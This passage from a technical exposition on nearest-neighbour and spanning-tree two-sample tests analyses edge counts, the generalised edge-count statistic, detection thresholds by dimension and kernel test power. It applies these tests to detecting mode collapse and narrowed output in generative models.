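$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula gives about $10^{10}$ points in 30 dimensions and $10^{20}$ in 65. Until the outer layer has that many points, they argue, its points can still have closer neighbours in the inner layer than in their own.

These numbers should not be taken literally. The calculation ignores the gaps between balls, and in 24 dimensions it gives about $10^8$ points, while the true maximum is 196,560. Random points are also not evenly spaced, and a real inner layer is not a single point at the centre.

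The conclusion is more reliable than the calculation, which uses large-sample theory. That theory assumes that nearest neighbours are closer together than they are in any realistic sample in 100 dimensions. *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing* (Chen, 2026) derives the distance from a standard normal point to its nearest neighbour when the dimension grows in proportion to $\log N$. In 100 dimensions, the formula puts this distance at about 77 percent of the distance between two typical points for a sample of 2,000, and still about 62 percent for a sample of a billion.

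By the same formula, the squared distance from the centre to a point's nearest neighbour in the sample of 2,000 is about 79 percent of the typical value. Central points are therefore more likely to be another point's nearest neighbour, even when all the points come from one distribution. If the generated sample is narrower, more of these central points are generated ones.

### Using both within-sample counts

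Since the two deviations cancel only when we add them, Chen and Friedman proposed keeping them apart. Let $R_1$ be the number of edges within the reference sample and $R_2$ the number within the generated sample. On a graph in which each point sends out $k$ edges, their expected values under random relabelling are

$$\mu_1=\frac{km(m-1)}{N-1},\qquad \mu_2=\frac{kn(n-1)}{N-1}.$$

Their variances and covariance depend on how often edges meet. Liu and Chen (2020), in *A Fast and Efficient Change-point Detection Framework*, worked them out for directed nearest-neighbour graphs. Let $E=kN$ be the number of edges. Among ordered pairs of different edges, let $A$ be the number that join the same two points in opposite directions, $B$ the number that share exactly one point, and $D=E^2-E-A-B$ the number that share none. Let $p_j$ be the probability that $j$ given points all receive the reference label,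 so that $p_2=m(m-1)/(N(N-1))$ and so on. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1)=(E+A)\,p_2+B\,p_3+D\,p_4-\mu_1^2,$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_1,R_2)=D\,\frac{m(m-1)\,n(n-1)}{N(N-1)(N-2)(N-3)}-\mu_1\mu_2.$$

The variance of $R_2$ follows by exchanging $m$ and $n$. No reshuffling is necessary to obtain these values, since they come directly from the graph. With $\Sigma$ for the resulting two-by-two covariance matrix, the generalised edge-count statistic is

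$$S=\begin{pmatrix}R_1-\mu_1 & R_2-\mu_2\end{pmatrix}\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}R_1-\mu_1\\ R_2-\mu_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

$S$ measures how far the pair of counts is from its expected value, relative to how much the pair varies by chance. A deviation in any direction increases $S$, and the test rejects when $S$ is large.

The statistic splits into two simpler parts. Define the weighted count and the difference as

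$$R_w=\frac{(n-1)R_1+(m-1)R_2}{N-2},\qquad R_d=R_1-R_2.$$

Subtracting each one's expected value and dividing by its standard deviation gives the weighted component $Z_w$ and the difference component $Z_d$. The weights make the two uncorrelated under random relabelling, and

$$S=Z_w^2+Z_d^2.$$

When the samples are large and the graph has no very large hubs (points that are the nearest neighbours of unusually many others), $Z_w$ and $Z_d$ behave like independent standard normal variables. $S$ then follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and exceeds 5.99 in 5 percent of cases under the null hypothesis. Chen and Friedman found this approximation adequate once the samples had a few hundred points. *Limiting distributions of graph-based test statistics on sparse and dense graphs* (2021) shows that $Z_w$ and $Z_d$ each become normal under weaker conditions than $S$ needs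 to reach its chi-square limit.

When the samples have equal size, both weights are one half and $R_w=(R_1+R_2)/2$. The number of cross-edges is then

$$kN-R_1-R_2=kN-2R_w.$$

A low cross-edge count is therefore equivalent to a large $Z_w$. The classical test uses only $Z_w$, not $Z_d$. When the sample sizes differ, the cross-edge count also depends partly on $Z_d$, with a sign determined by which sample is larger, so adding points to one sample can either help or hurt the test.

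### What the difference component measures

The difference $R_1-R_2$ has a direct interpretation on a directed graph. The edges that arrive at reference points are the $R_1$ edges from other reference points plus the edges from generated points. Generated points send out $kn$ edges, and $R_2$ of them stay within the generated sample, so $kn-R_2$ arrive at reference points. Hence

$$R_1-R_2=(\text{edges arriving at reference points})-kn.$$

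So $Z_d$ compares how often the two samples supply the nearest neighbour. It is negative when generated points fill that role more often than their share, and positive when reference points do. Its variance under relabelling is also simple. If $c_i$ is the number of edges arriving at point $i$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_d)=\frac{mn}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^N (c_i-k)^2.$$

If every point receives exactly $k$ edges, the variance of the difference is zero. Liu and Chen exclude this case because $\Sigma$ then has no inverse. At the other extreme, a few large hubs inflate the variance and make a real imbalance harder to detect.

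In low dimension, $Z_d$ contains almost no information. When neighbours are very close together, a point receives $k$ edges on average wherever it lies, because a crowded region has more potential neighbours but also more points looking for one. The limiting counts confirm this. With $a=m/N$ and $b=n/N$, Chen and Friedman's consistency proof uses the limits

$$\frac{R_1}{N}\to k\int\frac{a^2f^2}{af+bg}\,dx,\qquad \frac{R_2}{N}\to k\int\frac{b^2g^2}{af+bg}\,dx.$$

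They prove these limits for spanning trees, and Schilling's results give the same limits for nearest-neighbour graphs. Subtracting the second limit from the first leaves $k\int(af-bg)\,dx=k(a-b)$, which is also the value when $F=G$. So in a fixed dimension, any difference between the distributions shifts $R_1$ and $R_2$ in a way that changes $Z_w$ but leaves $R_1-R_2$ unchanged to first order.

The earlier example of eight points on a line shows this on a small scale. The graph had 2 edges within the reference sample and 3 within the generated one, against an expected 1.71 for each. The difference is $-1$, but no labelling of that graph can produce a difference larger than 1 in either direction. The generalised statistic is about 2.4, and 34 of the 70 labellings give a value at least as large, for a p-value of 0.49. The plain cross-edge count gave a p-value of 0.26, so including the difference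 only added noise here.

In high dimension it is the other way round. Chen, in the paper on nearest-neighbour testing, simulated 100 points per sample in 100 dimensions. When the centres were two units apart, the average values were 2.65 for $Z_w$ and 0.03 for $Z_d$. When the centres coincided but one sample had a standard deviation 8 percent larger, they were 0.23 for $Z_w$ and 3.86 in size for $Z_d$. (How the power of each component changes as the dimension grows is a separate matter.)

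The sign of $Z_d$ then indicates which sample is narrower, which the cross-edge total cannot do. It is negative when the generated sample is narrower. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) uses this sign to label the outputs of image models as under-dispersed or over-dispersed. The method combines three versions of the difference component and assigns a label only when their combined result is significant and the individually strong versions agree on the sign. This caution is sensible because about half of all random labellings of the points will give a negative $Z_d$.

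However, $Z_d$ can miss narrowing when the generated distribution is also shifted. Suppose the reference variance is $s^2=1$ and the generated variance is $t^2=0.8$. If $v^2$ exceeds 0.2, reference points are closer to one another than to generated points. Both within-sample counts then rise, $Z_w$ becomes large and $Z_d$ moves back towards zero. The test rejects, but the result no longer shows that the model's outputs vary less. With text, this could happen when a collapsed model also writes in a consistently different style from the human sample.

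### The price of a broader test

Because $S$ tests for differences in two directions, it is a little less sensitive in each. Chen and Friedman measured this trade-off with 50 normal points per sample and a graph of five successive spanning trees. In 100 dimensions, with centres two units apart, the cross-edge test rejected in 90 of 100 trials and the generalised test in 82. In 20 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.15, the cross-edge test rejected in 18 trials and the generalised test in 80. On these figures, the generalised test is clearly the better choice for a researcher who does not know in advance how a model has failed.

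The loss is larger for missing modes, because $Z_d$ contributes nothing to detecting them. A power of 50 percent at the 0.05 level requires $Z_w$ to average 1.645 in the classical test and about 2.23 in the generalised test. This average grows like $\sqrt N$, so the generalised test needs about 1.8 times as many points. For a model that keeps nine tenths of the reference distribution, the earlier figure of 1,600 pooled points in two dimensions rises to roughly 2,900.

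*A weighted edge-count two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (2016) recovers part of the loss by rejecting when the larger of $Z_w$ and $|Z_d|$ is high. Only large positive values of $Z_w$ count, since no difference between two independently drawn samples should make both cluster less than expected. With the normal approximation, the threshold at the 0.05 level is 2.12, and detecting missing modes then takes about 1.6 times as many points as with the classical test. The test also shows which component led to the rejection.

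### The edge pattern of each failure

The table gives the expected pattern for samples of equal size, relative to what random relabelling would produce.

| Generated sample | Within reference | Within generated | Cross-edges | Main signal | Depends on dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted centre | more | more | fewer | $Z_w>0$ | no |
| Missing modes | more | more | fewer | $Z_w>0$ | no, if neighbours share a mode |
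| Reduced spread, low dimension | more | more | fewer | $Z_w>0$ | yes |
| Reduced spread, high dimension | fewer | more | about as expected | $Z_d<0$ | yes |
| Exact copies of the reference points, $k=1$ | none | none | all | $Z_w<0$ | no |

The last column concerns only the direction of each change. Its size can depend on dimension in every row except the last.

If two distributions are symmetric about their centres and differ only by a shift, the two within-sample counts have exactly equal expected values in any dimension and for any sample size. Chen's paper on nearest-neighbour testing proves this by reflecting all the points through the midpoint between the two centres. The reflection swaps the two distributions but leaves every distance unchanged, so the expected counts must be equal.

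The row for missing modes is less obvious, because that failure looks lopsided. The missing modes raise $R_1$, but in the modes that the model keeps, generated points outnumber reference points, which lowers $R_1$ and raises $R_2$. For a model that reproduces a share $c$ of the reference distribution perfectly and drops the rest, the share of all edges that lie within the generated sample is

$$\frac{1+c}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+c)^2}=\frac{1}{2(1+c)}.$$

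This is half of the earlier within-sample total of $1/(1+c)$, so the reference sample has the same share. For a model that keeps half of the reference distribution, each share is one third, compared with one quarter without a collapse. Both shares would also be one third if the model had kept every human kind of output and invented as many new kinds. The two counts can therefore show that some modes occur in only one sample, but not which sample has them. To find out, a researcher would have to read the texts whose neighbours all come from their own sample.

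This also holds when the model keeps every mode but gets the proportions wrong. For example, reversing the shares of "tea" and "coffee" answers raises both counts equally. So $Z_d$ helps detect narrowness and $Z_w$ helps detect missing or misweighted modes, but only if the modes are well separated and each contributes several points to the sample.

The rows for reduced spread apply when a model's output is narrow within modes. If a model writes every genre of story but with little variation in each, a reference story's nearest neighbour may be a generated story from the same genre. Which of the two rows applies depends on the number of directions in which stories vary within a genre, not on the number of coordinates in the embedding. For $k=1$, the separate accuracies for real and generated images in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* are $R_1/m$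 and $R_2/n$.

Both counts fall only when reference points are copied. The version that takes the larger of $Z_w$ and $|Z_d|$ misses copying, just as the plain cross-edge test does. The generalised statistic can detect it, because it squares $Z_w$. The *Cursive* paper treats this sensitivity as a drawback in studies that match treated patients with similar untreated ones, where very close matches are the aim and should not lead to rejection. It is an advantage for generative models, since a researcher would want to know about copying. When the whole reference sample is copied and $k=1$, each point is its copy's only nearest neighbour, so every point receives exactly one edge and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The test must then use $Z_w$ alone.

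### Changing the graph or the distance

Another way to deal with the inner layer is to stop its points from serving as neighbours to everyone. Optimal pairing, the basis of Rosenbaum's test, does this by allowing each point only one partner. If a reference point takes a generated partner, some generated point loses one and must also accept a mixed pair. Two mixed pairs are longer in total than one pair from each sample, because

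$$2\sqrt{s^2+t^2+v^2}\;\ge\;\sqrt2\,s+\sqrt2\,t,$$

with equality only if $s=t$ and $v=0$. Sarkar and colleagues' simulation in 250 dimensions bore this out. The pairing test gained power as the narrower sample shrank, while the nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree tests lost theirs.

The advantage can be tiny, though. With $s^2=1$, $t^2=0.8$ and no shift, the two sides of the inequality differ by only 0.004, while a single distance on this scale has a standard deviation of about 0.03 even in 1,000 dimensions. This probably explains why Chen and Friedman saw so little benefit from pairing with standard deviations of 1 and 1.15 in 20 dimensions, where the test rejected in only 5 to 10 of 100 trials.

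Sarkar and colleagues' own remedy keeps the nearest-neighbour graph and the simple edge count but replaces the Euclidean distance. Their measure considers two points close if they are about equally far from everything else:

$$\rho_0(x,y)=\frac{1}{N-2}\sum_{z\neq x,y}\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\bigl|\,\|x-z\|-\|y-z\|\,\bigr|.$$

The sum runs over all the other points in the pooled sample. Take two reference points $x$ and $y$. In very high dimension, both are $s\sqrt{2d}$ from any third reference point and $\sqrt{d(s^2+t^2+v^2)}$ from any generated point, so every term is close to zero. If $y$ is a generated point instead, the two distances in each term differ. With $s^2=1$, $t^2=0.8$ and $v=0$, the average difference is about 0.075. A reference point's nearest neighbours are therefore other reference points, even though generated points are closer in Euclidean distance, so cross-edges disappear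 and the ordinary test works again.

If each sample has at least four points and the distributions differ in $s$ or have a shift with $v^2>0$, the power of this test at the 0.05 level tends to one as the dimension grows and the sample sizes stay fixed. This result assumes that the coordinates have bounded fourth moments and are only weakly dependent, so that distances settle near their limits. It also assumes that the difference is spread over enough coordinates that it does not disappear in the average. If the differences are smaller than the random variation in the distances, $\rho_0$ is mostly noise. In 100 dimensions the standard deviation of a single scaled distance is about 0.1, more than the 0.075 in the example. Text embeddings often vary mainly in a limited number of directions, so they may not meet these assumptions even when they have many coordinates.

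Neither $\rho_0$ nor the generalised statistic helps when the distributions have the same centre and total variance. Sarkar and colleagues compared two normal distributions, one with a variance of 1 in the first half of its coordinates and 2 in the second half, and the other with these variances swapped. As the dimension grows, squared distances within each sample and between the samples all approach 3 per coordinate, so Euclidean distances contain almost no information about the difference. Something similar could happen with a model that varies its vocabulary too much and its plots too little.

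For such cases they build the measure from distances that average $|x_q-y_q|$, $\log(1+|x_q-y_q|)$ or $1-e^{-|x_q-y_q|}$ over the coordinates $q$, instead of squared differences. These averages depend on the shape of each coordinate's distribution as well as its variance, and the resulting tests worked very well in the example. The tests still cannot detect a difference that lies only in how coordinates are correlated, unless the researcher first groups related coordinates into blocks. They also depend on the choice of axes, which usually have no particular meaning in an embedding. Rotating an embedding leaves its Euclidean distances unchanged but can alter these ones.

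Sarkar and colleagues also compared their modified-distance tests with the generalised nearest-neighbour test. In one simulation, the two distributions were mirror images, each an equal mixture of a tight and a wide normal component. The generalised test did worse than the plain nearest-neighbour test. This is consistent with the formulas, because mirror images give neither sample an advantage, so $Z_d$ can add only noise. The modified-distance tests did much better, although mixtures violate the assumptions behind the theory. On recordings of two kinds of lightning, with 637 measurements each, the generalised test again had much lower power than the plain one, and three of the four modified-distance tests did best. The generalised test can therefore be less powerful than the plain one, particularly when both samples contain the same mixture of tight and loose clusters.

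The new measure is slower for large samples. Computing it for one pair takes a pass through all the other points, so the total work grows like $N^3$. This made little difference with 80 pooled points but would make the computation slow with tens of thousands.

The modified distance also discards information about which sample is narrower. If it works perfectly, every point's neighbours come from its own sample, whichever sample is narrower. Both within-sample counts are then at their maximum and, with samples of equal size, $Z_d$ is zero. A researcher who suspects mode collapse would do better to compute the within-sample counts on the Euclidean graph as well, because only those counts can show that the generated sample is narrower.

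## How small a difference can the test detect when the dimension is fixed?

The test detects any fixed difference given enough data, so we measure its sensitivity using differences that shrink as $N$ grows. Take a family of distributions indexed by a parameter, such as the variances of a normal distribution. The reference sample comes from the member with parameter $\theta$ and the generated sample from the member with parameter $\theta+\delta h$, where $h$ is a fixed direction and the size $\delta$ tends to zero as $N$ grows. These shrinking differences are called local alternatives. Power tends to one if $\delta$ shrinks slowly enough, but stays at the significance level if $\delta$ shrinks too fast. The detection threshold is the rate of shrinkage that separates these two cases.

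The smallest difference a parametric test can detect is of order $N^{-1/2}$ if the test assumes the right family of distributions. For two equal samples totalling $N$ points from normal distributions with variance 1, the difference between the sample means has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt N$. With $N=10{,}000$, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level detects a shift of 0.033 standard deviations half the time. Bhattacharya showed that the nearest-neighbour test has no power against differences of order $N^{-1/2}$. In low dimension, its threshold is of order $N^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 points, $N^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $N^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many points with the parametric test and sixteen times as many with the nearest-neighbour test.

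### Why small differences nearly vanish

If reference points make up 51 percent of the pool in some region instead of 50 percent, two neighbours there share a label with probability $0.51^2+0.49^2=0.5002$ instead of 0.5. If they make up 60 percent, the probability is 0.52. An imbalance ten times as large has a hundred times the effect, so small imbalances barely change the count. A region with 49 percent reference points also gives 0.5002, so the count does not depend on the direction of the imbalance. A comparison of means does, which is why its response is proportional to the difference.

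The general calculation starts from the limiting share of within-sample edges, $1-2ab+2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$, where $a=m/N$ and $b=n/N$. Write the generated density as $g=f(1+\delta s)$, so that $\delta s(x)$ is the relative difference at $x$. For small $\delta$, $r$ is close to $a-ab\,\delta s$, and the share exceeds its null value by about

$$2a^2b^2\delta^2\,\mathrm{E}[s^2].$$

Over $kN$ edges this adds up to an excess of order $N\delta^2$ when $k$ is fixed. The noise in the count is of order $\sqrt N$, so the test can detect the excess only if $\delta^2$ is larger than about $N^{-1/2}$, which means $\delta$ must be larger than about $N^{-1/4}$.

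The threshold describes how the detectable difference scales, but not its size. For a shift of $\delta$ along one coordinate of a standard normal distribution, $\mathrm{E}[s^2]=1$, and with equal samples the excess share is $\delta^2/8$. Using Schilling's variance for two dimensions and $k=1$, the test has an even chance of detecting a shift of $\delta\approx0.29$ with 10,000 points. That is almost nine times the shift that the comparison of means can detect.

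This loss mostly does not apply to missing modes, so the edge count detects them much more easily than mildly under-represented ones. Where the model produces nothing, the relative difference is 100 percent however rare the mode is, so the excess of within-sample edges is proportional to the missing share rather than to its square. If a model drops a mode that makes up 4 percent of the reference distribution, the share of within-sample edges rises from 0.5 to 0.5102. If it produces that mode at half the proper frequency, the share rises only to 0.5017, and detecting the difference takes about 35 times as many points.

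### The effect of distance between neighbours

The calculation so far treats a point and its neighbours as if they were in the same place. In fact they are a distance of order $(k/N)^{1/d}$ apart, and the densities change over that distance. A steady slope has no effect on the number of points near $x$, because the density gains on one side what it loses on the other. Curvature does have an effect. Bhattacharya uses an expansion for the probability of falling within distance $\rho$ of $x$:

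$$V_d\,f(x)\,\rho^d\left(1+\frac{\nabla^2 f(x)}{2(d+2)f(x)}\,\rho^2+\dots\right).$$

Here $V_d$ is the volume of the unit ball and $\nabla^2 f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$, which is negative near a peak and usually positive in the tails. The correction is of order $\rho^2$, or $(k/N)^{2/d}$. When $f$ and $g$ differ by $\delta$, their corrections differ by an amount proportional to $\delta$, not $\delta^2$. When $\delta$ is small, this indirect effect can be larger than the effect the test was designed to measure.

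In Kanekar's one-directional count, here of edges from reference to generated points, the change in the expected value, divided by $k\sqrt N$, is approximately

$$-u\sqrt N\,\delta^2+w\sqrt N\left(\frac kN\right)^{2/d}\delta.$$

The constant $u$ is always positive, so the first term lowers the count, as the test requires. The sign of $w$ depends on the distribution and on the direction $h$ of the difference.

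If the generated distribution is narrower than the reference, for example, its density falls more steeply in the tails. A reference point in the tail then has more generated points on its inner side than the generated density at that point would suggest, which raises the number of edges from reference to generated points. This is a milder form of the effect in high dimension, where edges tend to lead to points in an inner layer.

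### The critical dimension

The first term becomes visible when $\delta$ reaches $N^{-1/4}$, and the second when $\delta$ reaches $N^{-1/2}(N/k)^{2/d}$. Suppose that $k=N^g$, so that $g=0$ means a fixed number of neighbours. The second term then becomes visible at

$$N^{-1/2+2(1-g)/d},$$

which is smaller than $N^{-1/4}$ only if $d>8(1-g)$. The integer part of $8(1-g)$ is the critical dimension. It is 8 for fixed $k$, the case that Bhattacharya analysed, and 6 or 7 for $g$ between 0 and 1/4, the range that Kanekar covers. Up to the critical dimension the threshold is $N^{-1/4}$.

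Above the critical dimension, the result depends on the sign of $w$. If $w$ is negative, both terms lower the count, and a test that rejects low counts detects differences from $N^{-1/2+2(1-g)/d}$ upwards. If $w$ is positive, the second term raises the count, and the first exceeds it only when $\delta$ reaches $(k/N)^{2/d}=N^{-2(1-g)/d}$. Between these two rates, the power of the one-sided test tends to zero. As $\delta$ grows, power falls from 0.05 to zero before it rises to one.

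A two-sided test, which rejects when the count is unusually low or unusually high, attains the better rate whether $w$ is positive or negative. If $w=0$, the two terms do not determine whether it does. The two-sided test has a stricter cut-off in each tail, 1.96 standard deviations instead of the one-sided test's 1.645, so it needs about 1.4 times as many points for an even chance of detecting a fixed difference that lowers the count.

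The table gives these rates for $N=10{,}000$, with all constants set to 1. At this sample size, $k=N^{0.2}$ is about 6.

| Dimension | Fixed $k$, $w<0$ | Fixed $k$, $w>0$ | $k=N^{0.2}$, $w<0$ | $k=N^{0.2}$, $w>0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or below | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.077 | 0.13 | 0.051 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.018 | 0.55 |

In 16 dimensions with fixed $k$, the one-sided test can detect a difference of about 0.03 in one direction, but the difference must be about 0.32 to be detected in the opposite direction. A larger $k$ widens this gap because more distant neighbours strengthen the curvature effect.

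For normal distributions, Kanekar finds that $w$ has the opposite sign to the sum of the changes in variance, so $w$ is positive when the generated sample varies less overall. A researcher who looks for too few edges from reference to generated points would miss this form of collapse. Edges from generated to reference points become rarer when the generated sample is narrower, so counting those would work better.

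When a symmetric distribution is shifted, the curvature effects on opposite sides of the centre cancel, so $w=0$. *A Kernel Measure of Dissimilarity between M Distributions* (Huang and Sen, 2022) gives a threshold of $N^{-1/4}$ in every dimension for a shift between two truncated normal distributions.

### Equal samples remove the extra term

The usual test counts cross-edges in both directions. Suppose the curvature effect changes the share of edges that run from reference to generated points by $a^2bQ$, where $Q$ depends on the distribution, the difference and the distance between neighbours. The same reasoning gives a change of $-ab^2Q$ for edges from generated to reference points. Together they come to

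$$ab(a-b)\,Q,$$

which is zero when the samples have equal size. Huang and Sen find the same factor in their theorem for the total count with fixed $k$. With unequal samples, a narrower generated distribution shifts the total the same way as in high dimension, upwards if the reference sample is the larger one.

A symmetry argument shows that the cancellation is exact. Suppose the two samples are the same size and a tiny change in the generated distribution shifts the expected total by an amount proportional to $\delta$. The same change to the reference distribution must shift it by the same amount, because the total does not depend on which sample is which. Making both changes would then double the shift. But both changes together leave the two distributions equal, so the expected total stays at its null value. The shift proportional to $\delta$ must therefore be zero, leaving only terms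 in $\delta^2$ and higher. The total count then has a threshold of $N^{-1/4}$ in any fixed dimension.

With equal sample sizes, the curvature effect is thus absent from the total count, so it cannot hide a difference there. It also cannot help a test on the total detect one, even if the test is two-sided. The effect remains in the separate counts. The number of edges from reference to generated points is $km-R_1$, so Kanekar's two-sided test is equivalent to a two-sided test on $R_1$, the number of edges within the reference sample. When the generated sample is narrower, $R_1-R_2$ changes by $-abQ$ as a share of all edges. For fixed $k$ and more than eight dimensions, the difference component $Z_d$ should therefore detect narrowing from $N^{-1/2+2/d}$ upwards even with equal samples.

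### Larger k and the two-sided test in simulations

Kanekar tested these predictions with 12,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 25 dimensions and 8,000 points from a normal distribution with different variances in ten of the coordinates. The tests used between 2 and 100 neighbours and a level of 0.1, with 100 trials per setting. When the variances increased overall, the one-sided and two-sided tests had similar power, and both generally improved with $k$. When Kanekar reversed the signs of these changes, the one-sided test had power close to zero even for the largest differences, while the two-sided test had about the same power as before.

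If the 12,000 points are the reference sample, the second case is a model that varies too little. The one-sided test fails with 20,000 points, despite its guaranteed success in very large samples, because the smallest difference it can detect shrinks slowly as $N$ grows. In 25 dimensions with fixed $k$, the difference must exceed a multiple of $N^{-0.08}$, and $N^{-0.08}$ is still 0.45 at this sample size. Every variance starts at 1, which leaves little room for a much larger reduction.

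In smaller simulations, Kanekar changed all the variances together in 2, 4, 6 and 10 dimensions. When the variances decreased, the one-sided tests with the largest $k$ got steadily worse as the dimension rose, while the two-sided tests with the same $k$ got steadily better.

Another experiment gave every pair of coordinates the same correlation $\rho$ and left each coordinate's variance at 1. In 25 dimensions, a positive $\rho$ raises the variance to $1+24\rho$ along one direction and lowers it to $1-\rho$ along the other 24. A model whose outputs differ mainly along a single theme might produce a distribution like this. The total variance does not change, so $w=0$ and the theorem gives no prediction. The one-sided test again had power close to zero, even for large correlations, while the two-sided test performed well.

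Kanekar repeated the variance experiment with the minimum spanning tree on 1,500 points and found no clear gap between one-sided and two-sided tests. This may be because the tree test counts cross-edges regardless of direction, so most of the curvature effect cancels with samples of 900 and 600. However, the comparison with the nearest-neighbour results is inexact because those used a larger sample.

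The theorem probably understates the benefit of a larger $k$. Below the critical dimension it gives $N^{-1/4}$ however fast $k$ grows within the permitted range. But it lets the two sample sizes vary at random, as independent Poisson variables. Under the null hypothesis, the expected number of edges from reference to generated points is about $kmn/(m+n)$. Substituting Poisson sample sizes gives this a variance of

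$$k^2N\,ab\left((a-b)^2+ab\right),$$

which is the whole of the null variance in Kanekar's theorem. At leading order, then, all the noise comes from the random sample sizes.

A permutation test keeps $m$ and $n$ fixed and avoids that noise. With equal sample sizes, the variance of the total number of cross-edges is about $(1+p)kN/4$, where $p$ is now the proportion of edges whose reverse is also in the graph. The noise grows like $\sqrt{kN}$ instead of $k\sqrt N$, and in low dimension the threshold improves to $(kN)^{-1/4}$. For the shift in two dimensions with 10,000 points, the size of shift that the test detects half the time falls from 0.29 at $k=1$ to between 0.14 and 0.17 at $k=10$.

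Larger $k$ also helped on text. Kanekar embedded newsgroup posts with a small sentence encoder and reduced the vectors from 384 coordinates to 200, which kept 90 percent of the variance. One sample had 500 baseball posts, and the other had 500 posts in a mix that varied from all baseball to all hockey. Power rose as $k$ increased from 1 to 40, and the one-sided and two-sided tests did about equally well. The theory of missing modes predicts this, since hockey posts form a separate group with few baseball posts nearby. The experiment did not include a sample that was merely less varied, where the choice between the tests should matter more.

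Recommendations for $k$ differ. Kanekar suggests at most $N/30$, because the normal approximation worsens as the graph gets denser. In a check with 2,000 points in ten dimensions, the approximation was good up to $k=50$ and slightly worse at 75 and 100. Huang and Sen use $N/10$ for testing with up to a few hundred points. To estimate how different two distributions are, they often prefer $k=1$, because distant neighbours bias the estimate towards zero.

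Neither rule accounts for rare modes. In a pool of 1,000 points, $N/30$ gives $k=33$. If the model misses a mode that makes up 2 percent of the reference distribution, a reference sample of 500 contains about ten points from it. Each has only nine possible neighbours from the same mode, so at least 24 of its 33 edges must lead to other modes. A researcher looking for small missing modes should use a smaller $k$ than one looking for a broad difference in spread.

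### What the theorems assume

Both theorems require smooth densities that are supported on the same compact, convex region and vary smoothly with a finite number of parameters. A model that produces nothing in part of the reference distribution's range violates the assumption of a shared region, and a model that returns the same text repeatedly has a distribution with no density. Normal distributions also fall outside the assumptions because they extend to infinity, but the simulations suggest that this matters little when the tails are thin.

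Huang and Sen point out that Bhattacharya proved the normal approximation for a fixed difference but only assumed it for a shrinking one, and they supply the missing proof. Their simulations with fixed $k$ show the same threshold when the sample sizes are non-random. For growing $k$, Kanekar expects the results to carry over to non-random sample sizes but does not have a proof.

For text embeddings, the more serious limitation is that the thresholds describe what happens as $N$ grows with $d$ fixed. The expansion keeps only the first correction for the distance between neighbours, which is reasonable only if $(k/N)^{2/d}$ is small. With $k=1$ and 3,000 points, this is 0.37 in 16 dimensions and 0.73 in 50. Reducing it to 0.1 takes $10^{d/2}$ points, which is $10^8$ in 16 dimensions and $10^{25}$ in 50. With a few thousand embeddings, the omitted terms can be as large as the ones in the formula,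 and the constants omitted from the rates also change with dimension. The thresholds therefore cannot predict the power of such a comparison, even if the intrinsic dimension is only a few dozen. The same limitation applies to the apparent improvement down the $w<0$ columns of the table, because each row describes a separate limit with $d$ fixed as $N$ grows.

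## What happens to power as the dimension grows?

How power changes with dimension depends on what stays fixed as we add coordinates. Suppose that in one dimension the reference distribution is normal with mean 0 and the generated distribution is normal with mean 1, both with variance 1. In $d$ dimensions, the generated mean could be $(1,0,\dots,0)$, so that each extra coordinate adds only noise, or $(1,1,\dots,1)$, so that each adds a new difference. Power in a simulation can therefore fall or rise, depending on which mean the researcher chooses.

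Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, found that earlier papers on the same kind of test had used both $(1,1,\dots,1)$ and $(1,0,\dots,0)$ without justifying either choice. The paper that used $(1,1,\dots,1)$ reported that dimension hardly affected power, while the one that used $(1,0,\dots,0)$ reported that power fell quickly.

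### Holding the information constant

Reddi and colleagues proposed a standard for such comparisons, which they call fair alternatives. As the dimension grows, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions should stay constant. If $f$ and $g$ are the reference and generated densities, this divergence is

$$D(G\,\|\,F)=\int g(x)\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence against $F$ a single generated point provides, on average, to someone who knows both distributions. For two normal distributions with unit variances and centres a distance $r$ apart, it equals $r^2/2$ in any dimension. Shifting the mean from the origin to $(1,0,\dots,0)$ is therefore a fair choice for comparing power across dimensions, because the divergence stays at 0.5. Shifting it to $(1,1,\dots,1)$ gives a divergence of $d/2$, so the problem gets easier as $d$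 grows.

They then tested the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel statistic. It gives each pair of points a similarity that decreases with distance, and compares the average similarity within samples with the average similarity between them. Power fell with dimension for normal distributions one unit apart, for Laplace distributions one unit apart, and for normal distributions that differed only in the variance of one coordinate (4 instead of 1). It fell at every bandwidth they tried, where bandwidth is the distance over which similarity fades. Distance correlation, a related test of whether two variables are independent, also lost power as the dimension grew.

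Kernel tests lose power because the MMD itself shrinks as $d$ grows. For the shifted normal distributions, its squared value falls like $1/d$ with the best bandwidth, and exponentially if the bandwidth is too small. For the single changed variance, it falls like $1/d^2$. A smaller MMD is harder to distinguish from zero, even though the error in estimating it has a bound that does not depend on $d$. Many people had expected kernel tests to cope well with high dimension because of that bound.

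For shifts, no test could avoid this loss entirely. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derived the power of the kernel test with a large bandwidth against a shift of $r$ standard deviations. With $n$ points in each sample and the same variance in every direction, it is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n r^2/\sqrt8-z\sqrt d}{\sqrt{d+n r^2}}\right),$$

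where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is 1.645 at the 0.05 level. A test designed only to compare means has the same power. The paper also proves that no test can do better against the least favourable shift of a given length.

By this formula, a 50% chance of detecting a shift of length 2 requires about 12 points per sample in 100 dimensions, 37 in 1,000 and 116 in 10,000. So fair alternatives are equally hard to detect in every dimension only if the researcher already knows the direction of the shift. Otherwise the researcher has to search through $d$ directions, which takes more data as $d$ grows.

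### Signal and noise in a squared distance

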